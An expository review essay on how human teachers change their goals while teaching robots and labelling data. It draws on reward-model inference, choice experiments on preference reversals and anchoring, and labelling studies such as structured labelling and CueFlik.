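# How people revise their goals while teaching a robot

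## Robot teaching and the assumption of a fixed goal

Robot teaching means changing what a robot does by showing it what to do, correcting it or judging its attempts, without writing code. The person doing this is the teacher, and the robot, or any other program whose behaviour changes in response, is the learner. Engineers use teaching because they cannot program a machine in advance for every kitchen and every user's habits. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, gives the examples of a kitchen robot that requests a demonstration when it meets a new tool and a wheelchair that changes how it navigates in response to its user's feedback.

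Most of the algorithms assume that the teacher knows what she wants at the start and doesn't change her mind. But people often watch the learner for a while and then narrow, extend or replace what they asked for. The learner then receives feedback that seems contradictory. The right response depends on the cause, because a new goal makes some of the earlier feedback out of date, while a slip of the finger does not.

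Teaching runs in a loop. The teacher gives feedback, the learner updates its policy (its current way of choosing actions), and the teacher responds to the new behaviour. Baraka and colleagues' definition of the field requires that the robot also act in ways that influence the human's input. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues describe the same cycle for learning programs in general, where each update immediately follows the user's input and is small enough for her to see the effect of that input. They report that some students who trained gesture-controlled musical instruments this way adjusted their goals to match what the learner could do.

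Feedback takes several forms. In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task herself or guides the robot's arm through it. To give a rating, she judges something the robot has just done, often only as "good" or "bad". She makes a correction by changing part of the robot's behaviour, for example by pushing its arm away from a shelf mid-movement. In a preference query, she sees two or more behaviours and chooses the one she prefers. Baraka and colleagues consider comparisons useful when nobody can say what the best behaviour would look like, but they add that a person wearing a robotic exoskeleton may find it hard to choose between two bad gaits.

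### One reward function for the whole session

An algorithm that learns from such feedback needs a rule connecting what the teacher does to what she wants. The usual rule begins with a reward function, R, which gives every behaviour a score. Nobody tells the learner what R is. It has to work back to R from the teacher's answers, and for preference queries the standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

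P(teacher chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

In the fixed-goal model, R stays the same from the first query to the last, and any variation in the answers is noise around that one set of scores.

In a task similar to one in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a laptop. Suppose the teacher's reward function subtracts one point for every ten seconds of the trip and one point for passing close to the laptop. Path A takes ten seconds and passes close, so it scores −2. Path B takes thirty seconds and keeps clear, so it scores −3. A leads by one point, so the formula gives the teacher a 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73, probability of choosing A. If path B took fifty seconds, A would lead by three points and the probability would be 0.95. If the two paths scored the same, it would be 0.5.

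The learner uses the same calculation to infer the reward function from the teacher's answers. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to this hasty reward function and a cautious one, in which passing close to the laptop loses three points. Under the cautious function, A scores −4, one point less than B, and the teacher picks A only 27% of the time. One answer of A therefore raises the probability of the hasty function from 50% to 73%, and three in a row raise it to 95%.

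*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the Bradley-Terry model the prevalent approach to learning from paired comparisons and notes that it accommodates a noisy or unreliable labeller. Because the model allows for some wrong answers, a single one does limited damage. Learning from comparisons also spares engineers from writing a detailed scoring rule by hand, which is hard when the robot works from camera images, as *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out.

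The same idea applies well beyond preference queries. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat almost anything a teacher does as a noisy choice from a set of options. A demonstration is a choice from all the paths the teacher could have shown. Switching the robot off is a choice between having it stand still from that moment and letting it continue. Their formula multiplies the scores by a number, β, that represents how reliably the teacher picks the better option (the formula above sets β to 1). Each piece of feedback then rules reward functions in or out. If two paths both reach the goal and the teacher prefers the one around the rug, the learner can discard the reward functions in which crossing the rug is good, but it has learned nothing about the value of reaching the goal.

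A fixed R also gives researchers a constant target to measure against. Merker and colleagues tested their method on simulated teachers with known, constant weights and reported that it beat the standard way of choosing queries by up to 30.8% when the learner could ask only a few. Without a constant target, the meaning of such a percentage would be much less clear.

A learner that assumes a fixed goal is slow to follow a change of goal, because it multiplies the probabilities of the teacher's answers together and so ignores their order. Suppose the teacher picks A three times and then B three times. The learner's probability for the hasty function rises to 95% and then falls back to exactly 50%, the same as if she had alternated between A and B. Even if she has given up the short path for good, the learner is still undecided, and she must choose B three more times before its probability for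 the cautious function reaches 95%.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call the assumption of static preferences convenient but unrealistic. They replace R with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind θ the person could be in, and let θ change from one step to the next. The model can then represent changes in how the person evaluates things. But because θ covers anything that affects her evaluation, including beliefs and emotions, a move from one θ to another shows that her judgement changed but not why.

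### Five explanations of a reversed judgement

In the mug example, the teacher has asked the robot to bring her coffee quickly. In an early query, the robot asks her to choose between the short path over the desk and the long detour, and she picks the short path. She then watches the robot practise. Twenty minutes later, she gets the same choice and picks the detour. At least five things could explain the change.

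She may have discovered a preference that she already had. Perhaps she has always disliked liquids near electronics, but the first clip didn't bring this to mind and she didn't think of it until she saw the mug tilt above the keyboard. The method of Merker and colleagues shows how this can happen with no change in R. It gives each feature of the task its own attention value in the choice formula, and a feature with a value of zero drops out. Under the cautious reward function, when she isn't thinking of the laptop, the short path scores −1 and the detour −3, so she picks the short path 88% of the time. Once she attends to the laptop, the scores are −4 and −3, and she picks the detour 73% of the time. If she discovered an existing preference, her later answers should settle on the detour, and she should be just as cautious around a phone or a tablet. Seeing the mug tilt earlier would have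 led her to the same preference sooner. Her later answers would deserve more weight than her first, which she gave without the relevant fact in mind.

Alternatively, she may have had no preference to discover. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that many human preferences are incomplete, so that for some pairs of outcomes a person has yet to form a preference. On this account, she constructed hers while choosing, based on whatever the options and their order made salient, and a different order could have led her to defend the short path. New options may change her preference again, but they may not, since a preference formed ten minutes ago can be quite firm. Stable later answers therefore don't show whether she constructed her preference or discovered it. An order test can distinguish the two by giving different people the same options in different orders and comparing their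 final preferences. Psychologists and economists have run choice experiments on this question for decades.

A third possibility is that "quickly" was a vague request and she has now refined it. She still wants speed but has added a condition about the laptop, which the original request didn't cover. If so, her earlier judgements should stand wherever the laptop plays no part, and she should go back to the short path if someone moves it off the desk. Merker and colleagues study a similar case. Their method sorts the features of a task into those the teacher's demonstrations covered well, those they left underspecified and those that are irrelevant. It keeps what the learner has inferred about the well-covered features, discards its inferences about the underspecified ones, and directs its queries at the latter. They assume, though, that a true weight for the neglected feature existed all along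 and that the teacher failed to convey it. A teacher who decides only when asked would give the same kind of answers, and the method could not distinguish the two cases.

She may also have changed how she teaches but not her goal. Suppose she never minded a path near the laptop, but the robot has been cutting the corner a little closer with every update, so she picks the detour to push it back. In a strategy shift like this, her answers should follow the robot's current behaviour, so she will favour the short path again once the robot starts making overly wide loops. If asked which path the finished robot should take, she would give the same answer before and after the shift. Feedback that depends on the learner's policy in this way is familiar from work on reward shaping, and experiments in which the researcher sets the goal can isolate it.

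Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, offer terms for separating a teacher's goal from her tactics. They showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of training, one cleaning a grid of floor tiles and one pushing a box of medication across a table, and asked after each video how the viewer would help the robot learn. They sorted the 204 answers into triggers (what in the robot's behaviour prompts the teacher to step in), objectives (what she wants to achieve by stepping in), signals (what she does) and strategies (her overall plan). A teacher can switch from advice to demonstration, or stop intervening altogether, while her objective stays the same. Hilpert and colleagues also suggest that objectives change, and that teachers may move from mastering a subtask to completing the whole task as the robot improves. This is thin evidence of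 goal revision, because someone who wants the medication delivered has good reason to talk first about finding the box and later about reaching the target, even if what she wants hasn't changed. The participants also could not intervene, so none of them experienced the results of changing a request.

The last explanation is that she made an error, either by misreading the clip or by pressing the wrong key. Errors should be scattered, with no drift towards the detour, and she should usually return to her first answer if the question is repeated. Errors should also be most common where the two options score about the same. The fixed-goal formula was built only for this case, and a single reversal fits it easily. With A one point ahead, she would choose B 27% of the time, but she would choose B five times in a row only about once in 700 runs. Standard fitting does not flag such a run, however.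 It shrinks A's estimated lead until the answers no longer look odd, so a lasting change of mind is recorded as indifference. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) states more generally that the formula allows for independent random noise, but not for hidden context behind an answer.

These explanations can combine, and one reversed answer is compatible with all of them. Telling them apart takes further queries designed for the purpose, such as repeating the same pair with the laptop gone or after the robot has overcorrected. Baraka and colleagues list a version of this among the field's open problems: how to distinguish poor teaching from an imperfect model of what the user wants.

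### How often the teacher sees the learner change

Four of the five explanations usually begin with something the teacher saw. What she can see depends on when the learner updates, which varies greatly between systems. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) propose a scale with four levels of coupling between teaching and learning. The last column below explains what each level means for a teacher whose goal is not yet fixed.

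| Level | When the learner updates | What the teacher can react to |
|---|---|---|
| No coupling | Never; the interaction leaves the policy as it was | Fixed behaviour, or a scripted show of progress |
| Singular | Once, after she has finished teaching | Her own demonstrations, until the session is over |
| Iterative | Between episodes or at milestones, for instance after each hallway | A new policy several times in a session |
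| Step | Continuously | Changes as they happen, if they are large enough to notice |

Hybrids combine levels. For example, a robot might adjust its grip pressure in real time but update its route map only at the end of the day.

Dallas and colleagues place each system on the scale twice, once by when its model changes and once by when the teacher gets the first explicit sign of a change. The two placements can differ in either direction. In some of the studies they reviewed, the robot learned nothing from the session, but its scripted gaze and responses suggested that it was learning, and teachers exaggerated their movements and altered their timing to suit it. In another, the robot moved to a new position between demonstrations but learned only afterwards. Teachers in that condition still attached more importance to giving it varied examples than teachers whose robot stayed still. In the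 opposite direction, one system ran a fast and a slow learning process side by side, but its users experienced a single continuous loop.

Dallas and colleagues kept only 20 of the 195 works in the reference list of Baraka and colleagues and do not claim to have made a systematic review, so their counts are a poor guide to how common each level is. None of the 20 had true step coupling. The distinction between actual and visible updates does not depend on these counts, and it matters for the woman with the mug. If her robot updates only after she has gone home, no change in its policy can have prompted her to pick the detour, and a strategy shift is unlikely unless something else made her think the robot had changed. If it updates after every trip, comparing when she reversed her choice with when the robot updated gives evidence about whether she shifted strategy.

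Preference queries complicate this a little because they show the teacher behaviour that the robot's current policy might never produce, so she can learn from the clips even when the policy isn't changing. In the method of Merker and colleagues, as in the active learning that it extends, the algorithm picks each pair of clips for the information it should give about R, given her answers so far. This saves time if her preference is settled, but if she is constructing it as she goes, her early answers help determine which clips she sees, and she forms her later answers from those clips.

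## Choice experiments on whether preferences are discovered or constructed

Psychologists and economists have long disputed whether people discover their preferences or construct them, mostly using experiments with gambles, consumer goods and unpleasant noises. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argues for construction. In his view, people facing complex or unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a job or a surgical treatment, work out an answer on the spot, using whatever method suits the question. They may start from a handy number and adjust it, or go by the single most important attribute. If people instead carried a complete ranking of the options in their heads and read off the top one, the way of asking shouldn't matter, just as two stones keep the same order of weight whether they are compared on a balance or weighed one at a time. Slovic calls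 this requirement procedure invariance, and he argues that preferences often violate it.

Simon et al. (2008) similarly summarise the wider literature as showing that people are often unsure what they prefer and change their preferences while deciding. Slovic doesn't extend the claim to every choice. Someone who has taken her coffee black for twenty years presumably already has a preference, but few people have practised telling a robot how to carry the cup.

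### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The best-known evidence against a single ranking comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They asked people about the same two bets in two different ways. One of their pairs was:

- P bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average.
- $ bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average.

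In the first experiment, 173 male students looked at pairs like this and chose the bet they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play it. No money changed hands. If a student values both bets on one scale, he should ask a higher price for the bet he chose. The answers for six pairs came out as follows:

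| | Higher price for the P bet | Higher price for the $ bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the $ bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

After choosing the P bet, the students asked more for the $ bet 83% of the time. After choosing the $ bet, they asked more for the P bet only 6% of the time. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals. The students rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the average was 3.10 for choices of the P bet that they later reversed and 3.06 for those they stuck to.

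Lichtenstein and Slovic then checked whether one ranking plus random slips could produce such a table, which is the fixed-goal model in another setting. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the P bet, r the probability that he slips when choosing and s the probability that he slips when pricing. He can land in the top right cell in two ways. Either he prefers the P bet and slips only in pricing, or he prefers the $ bet and slips only in choosing. The probability of that cell is therefore p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s). Writing out the other three cells in the same way, and labelling the top row a and b and the bottom row c and d, one can eliminate both error rates:

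p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side can't exceed 0.25 and the right side is about 0.29, so no value of p fits. The closest fit is p = 0.5, but the two kinds of reversal would then be equally common, and the observed shares were 42.5% and 3.1%. The calculation assumes that a slip is equally likely whichever bet the student prefers. It rules out one ranking with random errors, but defenders of stable preferences can still argue that students have one ranking and a systematic bias in pricing.

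The size of the effect depends on the method. When 66 students named the most they would pay for a bet, instead of the least they would sell it for, the reversal rate after choosing the P bet fell to 51%. The rate was 56% in a third experiment, in which 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel and answered every question three times. Lichtenstein and Slovic published an interview transcript with one student's answers to a pair of bets from that experiment. All three times, he chose a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600, but he priced the chosen bet at 400 points each time and the rejected one at 500, 650 and 550.

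Anyone who acts on such answers will steadily lose points. At his final prices, this student would buy the $ bet for 550 points, swap it for the P bet, which he prefers, and sell that for 400. He would have lost 150 points and own neither bet, and the same trades could then be repeated. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students and pressed them to change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing how this money pump works, and two insisted that their first answers reflected how they felt. One student said that his valuation of the $ bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

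His remark fits the explanation that Lichtenstein and Slovic prefer. A person pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. When she chooses between two bets, she has no such starting number, and the odds count for more. Slovic reports a later test of this idea with prizes that are harder to price, such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners. The reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. The starting number therefore seems to matter a good deal, though some reversals still occur without it.

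The reversals have survived many attempts to eliminate them. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment with patrons of a Las Vegas casino. For one typical pair of bets, 88% of all the gamblers and 87% of those who had just chosen the P bet asked more for the $ bet, so a gambler's choice was almost no help in predicting which bet he would price higher. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then ran a study openly designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. Slovic recounts that they listed thirteen objections, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They added incentives, allowed participants to say they were indifferent and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained.

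### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Consistent answers are not a reliable sign of a settled preference, although contradictory answers count against one. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount matching the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay, knowing that one of their answers might lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

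Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. In their example, a customer would find any price from $5 to $30 acceptable for an average wine, and any price from $10 to $50 for a rare one. When asked whether she would buy the average bottle for $25, she could answer either way, and she happens to say yes. To stay consistent with that answer, she must then value the average wine at $25 or more, and the rare one more highly. If she had said no, her later prices could have been lower and just as consistent. A person who remembers her earlier choices and wants to respect them will never contradict herself, whether or not she started with a preference.

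This weakens one of the signs of discovery in the mug example. A teacher who is as careful around a tablet as around the laptop may only be extending an answer she settled on ten minutes earlier.

Students pricing wine might be trying to guess its market price, so Ariely and colleagues next used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. They played 132 people a high-pitched, 30-second scream over headphones and asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept for noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, in nine rounds. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40. Participants had already heard the noise, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain why the first offer influenced them. Both groups asked for more to hear longer noises, in nearly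 the same proportions, and the gap between the groups did not narrow over the nine rounds.

Competition didn't remove the influence of the starting number either. In another experiment, groups of six to eight students bid against one another for the chance to be paid for listening. Within each group, the bids moved closer together over the nine rounds, but the level they approached depended on the number the group had seen at the start. Someone observing only one group could not have seen this influence.

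Most of the participants were students at one university, so the exact sizes of these effects may not carry over to other people or goods. Whatever the sizes, even a few people with consistent answers and an arbitrary starting point are enough to show that the two can occur together.

### The case for discovery

The strongest reply came from Plott, who had earlier tried to make preference reversals disappear. His chapter *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) introduced the discovered preference hypothesis. As *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) summarizes it, each person has coherent preferences, but her decisions don't necessarily reveal them. She is open to all sorts of bias when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough experience and enough at stake, she arrives at "considered choices" that reflect stable underlying preferences.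 On this view, the students with the noisy headphones were beginners at pricing, and their answers are weak evidence of what they would do once they had learned how.

Three findings support Plott, and the first two come from his opponents' experiments. First, most of the students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed their answers once they saw the inconsistency, as people correcting a mistake would, although the interviewers pressed them hard.

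Another comes from a study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman that looked for the source of the reversals. As Slovic describes it, they had each person choose between each bet and a sum of cash that fell between her prices for the two bets. Someone who had priced the $ bet at $6 might then take $5 in cash rather than play it. Only 10% of the reversals involved choices that contradicted one another, while the rest involved prices that disagreed with choices. Nearly two-thirds of all the reversals came from pricing the $ bet too high. A supporter of Plott can conclude that the choices show the real preference and that people lack skill at pricing. Slovic disagrees, arguing that calling the $ bet "overpriced" records the direction of the disagreement and doesn't make the choice any truer than the price.

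The most direct support for Plott's hypothesis comes from experiments that gave people practice. Slovic, who is skeptical of the hypothesis, reports that Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) finally eliminated preference reversals, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Plott would expect this result, but it is less clear that it shows discovery. A person who loses money whenever her prices and choices disagree has a strong reason to make them consistent, and she can do this by adjusting either one. The bidders in the noise auctions also learned to agree with one another, but around a number that came from the experimenter.

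Later tests with practice gave less support to Plott's view. Sugden, who is a party to the dispute, worked with Robin Cubitt, Graham Loomes and Chris Starmer to give people repeated, paid experience of the same tasks, sometimes in a market. They checked whether participants came to obey expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, in which a person weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Violations often persisted, though practice may have removed them in some cases.

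The hypothesis is also hard to refute. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, observe that it appears to shield the theory from contrary evidence, since people's choices count only after they have had adequate opportunities and incentives. If an anomaly persists after ten rounds, a defender can ask for twenty. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom Sugden quotes, raised a different objection, that Plott treats rational choice as needing no explanation and uses psychology only to explain errors. Kahneman compared this with a science of vision that studied illusions and took accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue, and the same cue helps them judge distance correctly on a clear day.

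In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott concedes that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour, but he keeps it because no alternative explains as much about bidding, speculation and signalling. That is a fair reason for an economist to keep using the theory to model markets, but it gives little reason to believe that a particular person already has a preference to discover.

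The better argument for discovery may be that the arbitrary numbers left much unchanged. In another experiment by Ariely and colleagues, 90 students priced noises, then ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or finding that they had bought spoiled milk. The number they had started from changed their prices but had no detectable effect on the ranking. An arbitrary number also had no clear effect on whether people preferred the noise to a painful squeeze of the finger in a vise.

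A similar effect appeared in a final experiment that did not involve money. In it, 59 people in Berkeley chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those first asked about one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those first asked about three minutes would put up with 162. People seem to have fairly firm ideas about which of two things is worse, but much weaker ones about how much of one they would trade for the other. A teacher could likewise be sure that she wants the robot to be quick and to stay away from the laptop. But her reward function also has to specify how many extra seconds the detour is worth, and she may have no settled view on that.

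### The order test

Both sides can explain why beginners contradict themselves and practised people don't. They disagree about whether the order of a person's experiences affects the preference she ends up with. If she already has a preference, each experience is evidence about it, and the evidence adds up to the same total in any order. If she is constructing one, her reaction to the first option can change how she judges the second.

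The order test uses this difference. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, show both groups the same options the same number of times but in different orders, and then ask everyone the same final question. Because the assignment is random, the groups should have about the same mix of underlying preferences, if such preferences exist. If preferences are discovered, the two groups should give the same spread of answers after enough experience, apart from chance. The answers may still differ if preferences are constructed, but they don't have to, since both orders may happen to lead people to the same preferences. A lasting gap is therefore evidence against discovery, but agreement is compatible with both accounts.

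Suppose people are shown suggested payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. Someone who treats all three as equally good evidence averages them and arrives at 50 cents in either order. Someone who gives the first suggestion a weight of 0.6, the second 0.3 and the third 0.1 arrives at 30 cents if the suggestions rise and 70 cents if they fall.

Ariely and colleagues ran a very similar experiment with 44 students. Each student heard three different but similarly unpleasant noises. After each noise, the students said whether they would listen again for a stated sum, then named the lowest payment they would accept. The stated sums were 10, 50 and 90 cents, rising for one group and falling for the other. After the first noise, the rising group asked for an average of 34 cents and the falling group 73. By the third noise, both groups had seen all three sums, and the rising group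 had just seen the highest, but it still asked for an average of 45 cents, against 63 in the falling group. The gap had shrunk from 39 cents to 18, so experience had some effect, but most of the change came with the second noise, and there was little sign that the two groups' prices would converge.

In the experiment with the 90 students, the order of the noises themselves varied. Half the students priced the shortest noise first and the other half the longest:

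| Length of noise | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Each column makes sense by itself. The students started with a vague price and adjusted it up or down, so those who heard the short noise first charged more for every noise. This is a rougher test, because only the 300-second noise came at the same point in both sequences, and the two groups had heard different noises before it. The order had no detectable effect on how annoying the students ranked the noise. The same people can therefore differ on one question and agree on another, and a researcher who asks only one of those questions will get a misleading answer.

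In a letter that Sugden reproduces, Kahneman described an informal case in which the order of the questions seemed not to affect people's final answer. He and his colleagues asked people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had already paid for, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People who heard about the lost ticket first often said they wouldn't buy another, then changed their minds when they heard about the cash. People who heard about the cash first said they would buy, and kept to that answer for the lost ticket. Kahneman took this to mean that people regard one way of looking at the problem as closer to what they really want. He saw nothing similar when he showed people that their choices between medical programmes had changed with whether the description counted lives saved or lives lost. They were dumbfounded, and neither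 answer felt more like their own. Kahneman gave no numbers for these casual observations, but they suggest that the result of an order test may depend on the problem.

Fatigue or boredom can also distort an order test, because the two groups will have judged different options by the time they are tired or bored, and a gap may reflect that instead of preference. Ariely and colleagues chose annoying noises partly because earlier work had found that people's sensitivity to them changes little with exposure. With other materials, a break before the final question would help. A gap can also appear because the experiment stopped too soon. According to *Preference Discovery*, an economic analysis of how people learn their own tastes, imperfect memory and chance differences between experiences may both make that learning harder. Someone whose first oyster is bad could take years to find out that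 she likes oysters. The best protection is to measure the gap repeatedly, because it should keep shrinking with experience if preferences are discovered. It didn't keep shrinking over nine rounds of noise, but those rounds took less than half an hour.

Finally, the test can only compare groups, because nobody can see the same options for the first time twice. A researcher could show half of a large group of teachers the short path over the desk first and the other half the detour first, and learn how far the order of the clips affects what teachers come to want. This would not establish whether a particular teacher would have formed a different preference if she had seen the clips in the other order.

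## Labelling and grading experiments in which standards change

An order test compares groups, but in some studies of labelling, researchers ask one person for the same judgement twice and check whether it has changed. A labeller is a teacher who sorts examples into categories, such as spam and ordinary email, so that a program can learn to sort new ones. At first, the category she wants the program to recognise exists only as her own idea, which can shift when she sees odd examples. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, named this shift concept evolution and examined it in five experiments.

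### The same 200 pages, four weeks apart

Nine machine-learning experts labelled 200 web pages, then labelled them again four weeks later. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016), a talk by one of the researchers, reports that the experts gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, on average, which means each expert changed about 37 labels on average. The standard deviation was 6.8 points, so a typical expert repeated between 75% and 88% of their labels. The experts presumably knew that inconsistent labels harm a learning program.

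The percentage of pages on which a labeller agrees with herself doesn't by itself show that her idea of the category changed. With two labels, yes and no, a labeller whose idea stays fixed but who mislabels one page in ten will agree with herself when she is right both times or wrong both times, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Someone who labels at random and says yes to one page in ten also agrees with herself 82% of the time.

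The direction of the changes is more informative. Suppose the probability that a labeller says yes to a particular page is p, and that p is the same in both sessions. The probability that she says yes and then no is p(1 − p), and the probability that she says no and then yes is (1 − p)p. The two are equal whatever p is, so the changes in each direction should roughly balance over the whole set, however careless she is and however hard the pages are. If b pages go from yes to no and c pages go from no to yes, the test statistic is

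χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and chance alone pushes it above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With 37 changed pages, a split of 24 to 13 gives 3.3, which is compatible with chance, and a split of 25 to 12 gives 4.6, which is unlikely to be chance.

Six of the nine experts had labels that changed significantly on a test of this kind. If all nine had only been making random slips, one would expect fewer than one such result. This is stronger evidence against the fixed-goal model than the 81.7% is, because a constant reward function implies a constant p for every page. The other three experts may also have changed their standards. A labeller who accepts a dozen pages she used to reject, and rejects a dozen she used to accept, has changed her category considerably, but the test will not detect it because the two changes cancel out.

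### Structured labelling

An ordinary labelling tool records each label but not the reason for it. Amershi illustrates the resulting problem with the question "Is this a cat?" Suppose a labeller working through 200 images hesitates over a poster of a cat, then files it under "cat". She does the same with the next two posters. By the fourth, she has realised that she wants live animals, so she files that one and four later ones under "not cat". The program now has three posters labelled "cat" and five labelled "not cat". Nothing in the data marks the five as her current view, so the program would give a new poster a 3/8 chance of being a cat. To repair the labels, she has to remember that she once accepted posters, then find them among the 60 or so images filed under "cat".

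Structured labelling keeps the two labels, "cat" and "not cat", but lets a labeller make groups inside each one. She puts obvious cases in a group called "definitely cat". When the first poster appears, she starts a new group under "cat" and tags it "cat poster". She adds the next two posters to it, and the tag reminds her what she decided about the first. She makes separate groups for lions and blogs. When she decides that she wants only live animals, she moves the whole poster group to "not cat", which changes all three labels at once. She can also split a group to treat its members differently, or merge two groups that she no longer wants to distinguish.

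An assisted version recommends a group for each new item and shows her similar items to help her decide. A patent, *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, describes ways of finding these groups. One method compares the words on two web pages, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. The software can also suggest a description for a group based on search terms associated with its contents.

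Kulesza and colleagues tested structured labelling in a controlled lab study. Amershi reports that people revised their labels significantly more often and labelled more consistently when they could use groups, and that they preferred this method to ordinary labelling. She also reports statistically significant differences between versions of the tool in label consistency, number of revisions and number of groups (p < 0.04 for each).

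The extra revisions have two possible explanations. People may change their minds just as often with an ordinary tool but leave the old labels alone because finding them is too much trouble. Or the tool may cause some of the changes, since naming a group makes a person think about where the category ends. The higher consistency fits both explanations. It also doesn't show that the final labels are closer to what people want, since labels, like the students' prices for wine and keyboards, can be consistent with one another even if the starting point was arbitrary.

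The method adds work for every item and saves work only when the labeller changes her mind. Suppose that choosing a group takes two extra seconds per image, or nearly seven minutes for 200 images. Suppose also that without groups she would spend three minutes rechecking 60 images each time she redrew the category. The groups then save her time overall only if she redraws it at least three times, which she may never do with a clear category such as photographs taken at night. But many people using an ordinary tool won't recheck the images at all, and for them the alternative to seven minutes of extra work is a set of contradictory labels.

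A robot could store its teacher's answers in a similar way. If the woman with the coffee had tagged some of her early choices "close to the laptop", the robot could reverse those when she changed her mind and keep what she had told it about speed. This works only if she happened to tag her choices by the feature that later mattered. A labeller who had put posters and drawings into one group called "not photographs" would have to pick out the posters by hand.

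Ambiguous categories also cause trouble when many people share the labelling. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, point out that writing complete guidelines for paid online workers is often impractical even for seemingly simple concepts, so workers interpret the category differently. The usual checks for poor work don't fix this and can lead an employer to reject honest work. A learner that treats every reversal as an error likewise rejects honest judgements from a single teacher.

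Disagreement between workers can also help the person who wrote the category. Park and colleagues (2024) had 16 people use DynamicLabels, a tool that collects labels from a crowd and helps machine-learning practitioners revise their own label sets in response. The feedback helped practitioners find weaknesses and edge cases they could have overlooked, and they adopted some labels the crowd had invented. Other people's judgements can therefore prompt a revision without the labeller working through more examples herself.

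### Taking labels back after seeing the model

In the studies so far, people changed labels because of the items they were sorting. When a program retrains after every label, people can also react to the program's behaviour. CueFlik, a research system for image search, works this way. A user looking for a kind of picture that is hard to describe in keywords, such as "pictures with quiet scenery", gives examples that fit and examples that don't. CueFlik adjusts the weight it gives to colour, brightness, edges and texture to separate the two sets, then reorders the search results.

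*Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011) describes how people using CueFlik often kept adding examples after the model had stopped improving. Their final models were worse than their best earlier ones, which they often could not get back to. The researchers therefore built a version that let users delete examples, undo and redo steps, or return to an earlier model. People used these functions in 68% of the tasks where they were available, and their final models were better for the same amount of time. One participant said that working without the functions was like typing without a backspace key. The original report, *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2010), reports the improvement for difficult concepts.

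The benefit came from being able to go back, and a display for comparing recent models added nothing measurable to it. The display showed each model's top images and a graph of its estimated reliability, which CueFlik calculated by hiding one example at a time and checking whether a model trained on the rest classified it correctly. With this display, people took more time and more actions but did not produce better models. Some treated the graph as a score to raise, and one admitted to wanting it to go up "instead of concentrating on [the results]".

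Most of that 68% probably isn't evidence of goal revision. Amershi and colleagues wanted users to ask how different labels would affect the system "in relation to my goals", and someone who removes a confusing example because the results got worse is doing this. Her idea of quiet scenery can stay the same, so this is a strategy shift in the terms used for the mug example. The researchers also needed a fixed standard to compare final models, so their measure of quality could not count a participant's change of goal as an improvement. The nine experts had less reason to use such tactics, because their task was to sort pages, not to steer a model.

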